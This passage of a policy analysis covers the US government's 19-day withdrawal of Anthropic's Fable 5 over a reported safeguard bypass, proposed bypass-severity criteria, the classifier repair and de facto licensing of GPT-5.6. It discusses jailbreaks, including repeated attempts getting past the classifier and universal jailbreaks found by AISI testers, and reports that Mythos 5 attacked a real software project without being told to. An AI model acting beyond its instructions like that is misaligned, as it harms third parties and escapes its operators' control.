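After restoring the model, Anthropic published a fuller draft in which the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The developer may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it.

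A bypass that scores zero on the first criterion counts as level 0, and the other criteria are not scored. By Anthropic's account, the bypass that led to Fable 5 being taken offline would therefore be level 0, however easy it was to use. The result depends almost entirely on one comparison, which in this case was made by Anthropic, the model's developer.

That comparison also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A bypass that helped a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is the right way to measure what one bypass adds. But as with the clauses about rivals in company policies, one model's score falls when other companies release dangerous models, even though those releases help attackers.

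The criteria are still a clear improvement on having none, and two people could use them to find out exactly where they disagree. They would be more useful if each level led to a fixed response. The draft comes from Anthropic and partners such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and it is about how developers should respond, so it doesn't settle when a government may withdraw a model. An invented rule, written before launch, could have done so:

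> If anyone reports a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards, CAISI will try it within three days on 50 tasks that Mythos 5 can do but no widely available model can. If it works on any of them, Anthropic will send all cybersecurity and programming requests to Opus 4.8 until a fix passes the same test. If it works on none, Fable 5 stays available, and Anthropic has 30 days to fix the fault.

### The repair and the promises

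Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The figure covers only that technique. Anthropic also says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. This second claim matters because someone who made 70 attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, would probably get through at least once.

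CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the best outside confirmation in the episode, but the public heard it from Anthropic, which needed it. It also counts against the order, because it suggests that the government withdrew a model whose safeguards its own testers rated highly.

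The repair made the model less useful because the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine programming, an increase that Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also noted. Anthropic didn't publish the size of the increase, so outsiders couldn't judge whether blocking a minor bypass was worth the extra false alarms.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who these users were and could cut them off. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

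Under the terms reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for joint work with the government. The table sorts the main requirements by how fully each had been confirmed when Fable 5 returned.

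| Requirement | When stated | Confirmation by July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | April 7, with no pass mark | Anthropic's own judgement, using internal and outside tests |
| A block on the bypass Amazon reported | After release, and the letter gave no details | Anthropic's figure of over 99%, and CAISI's tests |
| Fewer false positives | June 9 | None, and the repair had increased them |
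| Early access for government testers to important new models | June 30 | A promise |
| Reports of malicious activity to the government | June 30 | A promise |

The promises resemble deferred conditions, but Anthropic's published list includes no deadlines or consequences for missing them. The government could still reimpose the controls.

Anthropic reports in the system card for Fable 5.1, a later version, that the model's safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. In October, the company also set up three levels of access for security professionals, so that more of them could use its models with fewer blocks.

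These requirements dealt only with people misusing the model, not with what it might do by itself. In AISI's test that July, however, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without being told to target it.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

While Fable 5 was offline, the government intervened in the release of a rival company's model, this time before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied, releasing the model to about 20 customers on June 26, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch.

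This was a better way to intervene because no customer lost a product they already relied on, and the delay before clearance was less than two weeks. But twenty trusted customers are unlikely to attack a model the way criminals would. The company accepted the arrangement as a short-term step and said it shouldn't become "the long-term default".

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. He points out that the June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement ten days before the government acted against Anthropic. In his view, no single step created a licence, but when the White House made its request to OpenAI, the company could see what had happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation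 for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

A post by Lutnick supports this reading. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

The administration finished its review framework in early August but didn't publish it. Two months later, Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what this left unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see the framework, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could directly affect safety, because AISI, a British body, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before launch.

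Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court and trying to label it a supply chain risk, so some people suspected the June order was punishment. The treatment of the two companies doesn't remove that suspicion. Testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 when the government withdrew it, whereas AISI, with inside help, found one in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. The difference may be justified, since Anthropic's model may have been more dangerous without its safeguards, and outsiders could check this if there were a published standard.

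Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Both mainly object that the government had no such process in June, when Anthropic had to guess what it needed to fix from a letter that gave no details.
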